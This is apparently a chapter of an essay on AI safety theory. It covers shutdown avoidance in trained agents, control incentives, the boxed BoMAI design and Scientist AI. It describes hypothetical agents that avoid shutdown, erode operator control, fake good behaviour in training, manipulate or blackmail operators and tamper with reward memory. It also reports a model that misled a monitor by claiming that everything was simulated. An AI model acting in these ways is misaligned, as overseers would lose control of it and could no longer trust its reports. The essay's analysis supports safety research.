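Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study how a trained agent behaves in a situation it has never seen. They assume the agent has learned a goal, which they represent as a reward function. Many goals may fit its behaviour in training. For example, one agent trained on the video game CoinRun always found a coin at the end of the level, so its behaviour fitted both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals that fit the training behaviour the training-compatible goal set.

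In the new situation, the agent can shut down or go on to other states. It never visited the shutdown state or the others in training, so swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of another state produces a goal that fits the training data just as well. If the agent can keep returning to that other state, it can collect the reward there repeatedly, but it can collect the shutdown reward only once. Swapping rewards therefore turns each goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

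The agent must also give enough weight to later rewards. Entering a state on the fourth step and staying there forever is worth more than a single immediate visit only if γ³/(1 − γ) is above 1, which requires a discount rate γ of about 0.68 or higher.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit the training data. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state from training. The last assumption is strong, since a robot that faces a new choice can usually go back to somewhere familiar. The swap also seems to require that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training, because a large enough reward there could have made a different action best. The random choice of a goal is also open to Thorstad's objection to counting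 goals.

For an agent trained in a simulator and then used in the real world, the result applies only if a single set of states includes both. The learned goal must assign rewards to real situations, including being switched off. A chess program's goal probably doesn't, so the swap can't be made. The assumption is more plausible for a language model, which can represent a real shutdown even if its training included only simulated ones.

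### Can habits add up to a plan?

Selection can act only on behaviour that has occurred and affected a score. Suppose an agent can protect its power supply by taking five actions in sequence, and has a 0.1 probability of choosing each one correctly. If the sequence has no effect until it is complete, the agent will complete it about once in 100,000 attempts. If each correct action raises the score and training keeps it, the agent needs only about 50 attempts in total. Thompson ran into this difficulty when he scored circuits only by whether the voltage was above or below a threshold. Those experiments failed, and he succeeded only with a score that rewarded very small improvements.

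The length of the trial also limits what selection can favour. The machine in the earlier example could guard its switch by giving up one step of work. In a trial of K steps, it then earns K − 1, while a machine that doesn't guard averages 10 × (1 − 0.9^K). With five steps, guarding earns 4 and not guarding averages about 4.1. With six, guarding earns 5 and not guarding averages about 4.7. A planner with an accurate model could see the benefit of guarding without trying it, but selection in five-step trials would remove the habit.

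This is some reassurance about long, elaborate schemes, since most would earn no reward until the end. But small steps can still lead a long way if each has some benefit of its own. Bird and Layzell give the example of a bone that was once part of the gills in fish, later supported the jaw, and now carries sound in the ear. A job scheduler might similarly learn to send fewer alerts, then to start long jobs when the operator is away, and so on, until the operator had considerably less control. Each habit would need to raise the score, but nobody would have to intend the result.

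A more worrying version of the reply is that training could select for a planner. If looking ahead improves scores on many tasks, training may strengthen the parts of a network that do it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable trained agent may pursue internal goals using its own model of the environment. In his thesis, Turner imagines agents that learn to value survival and resources because these helped with their training tasks, and that later cooperate to take power from people. He adds that the scenario is too detailed to be likely exactly as described. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that such an agent might behave well in training because it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. The resulting rewards would reinforce its goals, and it could pursue them in new ways once training ended.

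Such an agent could carry out a plan that had never earned a score, so the limits on selection would no longer apply to it, though the limits of its model still would. A planner that emerged from training in a chess simulator would have learned only from chess, and the reply gives little reason to expect it to prevent people from unplugging it. The reply is more serious for agents trained on live computers or with real users, where outside variables often affect the score and modeling those variables would help the agent improve its score.

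## Can an agent learn that the outside world is of no use to it?

A chess engine doesn't interfere with its power supply because its model of the world doesn't include one. That protection may disappear if further training widens the model. An agent could also stay inside its domain because it knows about the outside world and correctly believes that changing anything there would bring no reward. Learning more wouldn't undermine that belief as long as it stayed true.

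Suppose two programs sort a company's invoices, and their rewards are fixed before an accountant sees their work. The first program's model leaves out the accountant, while the second program knows that the accountant can't affect its reward. If the company later lets the accountant revise the rewards, the second program will have a reason to influence the accountant as soon as it learns of the change. The first will have no such reason until it learns that the accountant exists and can affect its reward. So neither ignorance nor a true belief protects people permanently, because the agent can learn more and the world can change.

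A true belief provided protection in the case of Turner's AI in a separate universe, but the belief was true only because nothing the AI did could reach the other half. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter have tried to design an agent on Earth with similar protection.

### A test for an incentive to control something

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether an agent has a reason to influence a particular variable. The test represents the situation as a causal influence diagram, which has one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility, and others for the remaining relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Choosing a whole policy in an MDP can count as a single decision, so the test covers the planners discussed so far.

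An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision's effect on that variable makes a difference to its utility, apart from the decision's other effects. Suppose a recommender earns a point per click and can show a user ten political posts or ten apolitical ones. Political posts make the user angry. An angry user clicks on 8 of the political posts, while a calm user would click on 5 of them or 6 of the apolitical ones. The recommender does best by showing political posts, which earn it 8 points. If it showed them but the user stayed as calm as apolitical posts would have left them, it would earn only 5 points, so it has an incentive to control the user's mood.

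Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility. Here the path runs from the posts through the user's mood to the clicks. Without such a path, no choice of numbers could produce the incentive. A path only makes the incentive possible, and we can't determine its strength from the diagram alone.

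The agent must be able to affect the variable. The recommender might get more clicks if the user had held different opinions to begin with, but it can't change the past. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used a broader idea, an "intervention incentive", which exists whenever the agent would gain from being able to set a variable as it liked. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that that idea overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour, because it includes things the agent can't achieve.

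The test also suggests a remedy. Designers could have a separate model predict how often the user would click in their original, calm mood, and base the recommender's reward on that prediction. Political posts would then earn 5 points and apolitical posts 6, and the user's later mood wouldn't affect the reward. This works only if the separate model's predictions don't reflect the effects of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own.

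An agent can still change a variable that it has no incentive to control. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy might affect a variable in the same way even though that variable doesn't influence the utility. The delivery robot did this when it took the faster route through a neighbour's flower bed, so an agent that passes the test can still do harm.

### One diagram for the environment and one for the model

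The test requires a diagram with the right causal arrows, but we can draw one for the environment and another for the agent's model. For the machine that earned reward until someone switched it off, the environment's diagram has a path from the machine's decision to whether people can use the switch, then to whether the machine stays on, and then to its reward. If the machine's model omits the switch, the model's diagram doesn't contain that path.

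We predict what a planner will do from its model's diagram, and in that diagram this machine has no reason to guard the switch. Selection depends on the environment's diagram, which is why the copy that happened to block the switch scored best.

The model's diagram can also contain a path that the environment's diagram lacks, so an agent might try to use an outside route to reward even after its designers have removed every one. Cohen and his co-authors had to deal with this problem in their own design.

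### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* introduced BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a variant of AIXI. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) develop the design further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Cohen and colleagues include the operator because nobody knows how to score some tasks automatically, such as making a good argument, and not for safety.

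BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only its reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode. So nothing it causes outside can increase that reward.

For example, suppose an episode has ten steps, and BoMAI can earn 0.6 per step by doing its task. It could instead spend some of the episode persuading the operator to go out and rig the reward system. It would lose 2 points in this episode, but earn 1 per step in every later one. An agent that also cared about the next 99 episodes would gain 0.4 × 10 × 99, or 396 points, from them. BoMAI cares only about the current episode, where it would lose 2 points, so it doesn't do this.

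In the environment's diagram, BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world through the operator, and the outside world can affect later episodes. But no path leads from its actions through the outside world to the current episode's reward. The design needs both the sealed room and the short horizon, because without the seal BoMAI could benefit from outside events during the episode, and with a longer horizon it could benefit from them afterwards. It may still seek power inside the room, such as by manipulating the operator.

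This argument doesn't require BoMAI to be ignorant of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues expect that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without ever observing it directly. One clue could be that operators leave the room and come back with new information.

At the start, however, BoMAI knows nothing about its situation. Like AIXI, it considers a huge class of possible worlds, but it plans with only the most probable one instead of averaging over them all. A small probability was enough to give the box-packing robot a reason to rewire its counter, but BoMAI wouldn't act on such a hypothesis unless it became more probable than all the others.

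In some episodes BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions. It does this more often when it expects to learn a lot, and the probability of exploring falls to 0 over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among BoMAI's hypotheses. That assumption makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice, because BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

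### Making the agent believe it

Even if outside events can't affect an episode's reward, BoMAI might believe that they can. Experience will correct many false beliefs, but Cohen and colleagues identify one that it can't rule out. The computer stores each reward in memory, and someone could alter that memory after the operator leaves. BoMAI might treat the stored number as its true reward and trick the operator into starting an outside process that changes that number.

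If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the stored reward has always matched the one the operator typed, so the two hypotheses fit BoMAI's observations equally well. Cohen and colleagues conclude that nice properties in a causal diagram don't guarantee that the agent behaves nicely.

Since the evidence can't settle the matter, the proposed solution is to change BoMAI's prior, the probabilities it gives its hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Each hypothesis is a program that alternates between two phases. During an episode, the program reads BoMAI's actions and outputs observations and rewards, but it can use only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output anything.

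The prior weight of each program includes a factor of β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the program uses and β is between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells divide the weight by 1,024 if β is 1/2, and by 10^20 if β is 0.01. The 2021 version also counts the program's internal states, since doubling their number has the same effect as adding a cell of memory.

An accurate program can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode. No information from outside can enter the room until the door opens, so the program can calculate what happened outside after the episode ends. A program that makes this episode's reward depend on the outside effects of BoMAI's actions has to calculate those effects before it outputs the reward, which should take more memory. The penalty doesn't limit how detailed BoMAI's model of the outside world can be between episodes.

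Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it predicts matches some real quantity that doesn't depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. Their space requirements assumption is that any non-benign model that predicts the results of BoMAI's behaviour almost perfectly needs more memory than the true model. Given this assumption, they prove that

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0

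The proof first shows that BoMAI's chosen model eventually predicts almost perfectly. By the assumption, that model must then either be benign or need more memory than the true model. A small enough β makes it unlikely that BoMAI keeps choosing models that need more memory. For example, if the true model starts with more than 1,000 times the combined weight of all those models, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to them forever is below 1 in 1,000. If it stops returning to them, it eventually chooses only benign models.

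A severe memory penalty can delay the agent in learning the true model, because that model needs memory too. Suppose it needs 100 more cells than a cruder model, and each episode's evidence doubles its weight relative to the cruder one. If nothing else separates them, the true model catches up after 100 episodes when β is 1/2, but only after about 665 when β is 0.01. A stronger guarantee about the long run can therefore mean a longer wait. The theorem doesn't limit the wait, so it doesn't establish that any particular episode is safe.

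Cohen and colleagues give an informal reason for optimism about the early period. BoMAI should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor could teach it this deliberately. They expect it to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully address the memory problem. BoMAI could learn this and still think that someone could later change the rewards it had already earned.

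### Does a false route to reward need more memory?

To test the space requirements assumption, Cohen and colleagues surveyed existing agents on a public leaderboard for ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they considered the neural network agents that scored above the median and picked the one whose widest layer was smallest. They used that layer's width as a stand-in for memory, and the number of values describing the task's state as a stand-in for the size of the environment.

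Larger environments generally went with wider networks. The network was 8 wide for a pendulum-balancing task with 3 state values, 64 wide for a lunar lander with 8, and 400 wide for a two-legged walker with 24. A harder version of the walking task also has 24 values, but its network was 1,600 wide, so a task's difficulty seems to matter as well as its size.

This is weak support for the assumption, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim it settles the matter. Different people built the agents, and a network can choose good actions without predicting what happens next, so its width may not measure the memory a world model needs. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing one environment with a larger one that contains it. A more direct test would be to train small models of a simulated room until they predicted equally well, then check whether those that included a false route to reward outside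 the room used more memory.

The survey also provides no evidence about stranger hypotheses. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about the proposal, lists a $120 prize for Wei Dai's objection about simulated aliens. The worry is that a short program could describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve and deliberately predict what BoMAI will observe. They could predict correctly until BoMAI relied on them, then make a harmful action look rewarding.

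Such a program wouldn't be benign, so the assumption implies that if it predicts almost perfectly, it needs more memory during episodes than the true model. That isn't obvious, because the aliens could do most of their thinking between episodes, when memory use doesn't count, and keep only a short list of instructions for the episode itself. The theorem is valid if the assumption holds, but this objection is a good reason to doubt the assumption. The objection also makes the early period more worrying, since a single bad episode might do serious harm.

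### Harm without outside ambitions

An agent with no use for the outside world can still give bad answers. BoMAI has an incentive to convince the operator, and a correct answer helps it do that only if the operator can recognise that the answer is correct. Paul Christiano won a prize for a comment about how answers that look good can differ from answers that are good.

Cohen and colleagues don't consider such deception dangerous, because people could discover the mistakes and adjust the system. In the next episode, for example, the operators could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its earlier proposal. This is less reassuring if people act on the proposal before finding its mistakes. Suppose BoMAI recommends a recipe for a cheap fertiliser that later poisons a river. The poisoning doesn't affect its reward, so it has no reason to choose a safer recipe unless the operator would notice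 the difference during the episode.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would be indifferent to whether the threat was carried out. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing there. They also doubt that a threat of global catastrophe would be the most credible one. The first reply is strong if the operator knows which actions to avoid. But as they acknowledge, an operator may serve BoMAI's plan without knowing it, and avoiding every action based on the conversation would make the episode useless.

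One variant is meant to reward useful answers instead of convincing ones. At the end of each episode, the operator reads about a possible event and estimates how likely it is. BoMAI aims to make these estimates more accurate, and it judges their accuracy using a log of how earlier events turned out. To stop BoMAI from rigging the log, the designers have it predict future entries as if its actions couldn't affect them. This variant therefore combines both kinds of protection, because BoMAI can correctly believe that outside events won't change the operator's estimate in time, while its model is designed to leave out any influence it has on the log.

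### STEM AI and Scientist AI

STEM AI, Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, relies mainly on keeping a model ignorant. Developers would train it only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect it to check that it wasn't considering anything else. It would be much harder for a model that had never learned about people to manipulate them.

Hubinger raised a serious objection himself: a model whose reasoning is limited to technical problems could still design a system with a broader scope. If someone asks it for a program that discovers better batteries, the best program might be a planner that models laboratories, budgets and people. He replied that developers would also need to make the model myopic, like BoMAI, or make sure that it isn't optimising for anything. He hoped that these properties would be easier to check in a model with no knowledge of people. The reply is reasonable,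 but it means that ignorance alone does not make the model safe. A myopic designer would be safe because it would gain nothing from what its designs did later.

Keeping such a model ignorant may also be hard. The filtering experiments described earlier suggest that developers can remove a specialised subject from the training data, but not a fact that the remaining data imply. An engineering course that covers processors and power grids implies a lot about the machine running the model. Many developers now give such tasks to broad language models instead.

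Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025, and later that year Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Scientist AI would learn about the whole world, including people. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would use them to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. It is meant to have no goals that it could pursue through its answers. Its protection therefore depends on the system choosing its answers without regard to their effects, as the consequence-blind oracle would, rather than on ignorance or a belief that the outside world is useless.

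The answer depends partly on whether a path leads from the agent's output through the outside world to its score, which the causal-diagram test checks. Suppose training scores a forecast of whether a bank will fail by its squared error. If the system gives a 10% chance, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 10% of the time, for an average error of 0.09. If it gives a 99% chance, depositors panic and the bank fails 99% of the time, for an average error of about 0.01. The alarming forecast scores better because a path leads from the forecast through the depositors to the score. Scoring the system only on events its forecasts couldn't have influenced removes that path.

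The main objection to Scientist AI is that people want systems that act, and anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying that action out. Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to restrain agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough. Developers who use it could make their agents safer, but it can't stop others from building agents without it.

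Mythos 5's repeated claim that everything was simulated apparently misled Anthropic's monitor, and a guardrail of this kind could fail the same way. That monitor wasn't a Scientist AI, which should treat an agent's claims as evidence to explain, not as facts. But whether a trained network would do this reliably depends on its training as well as its design.
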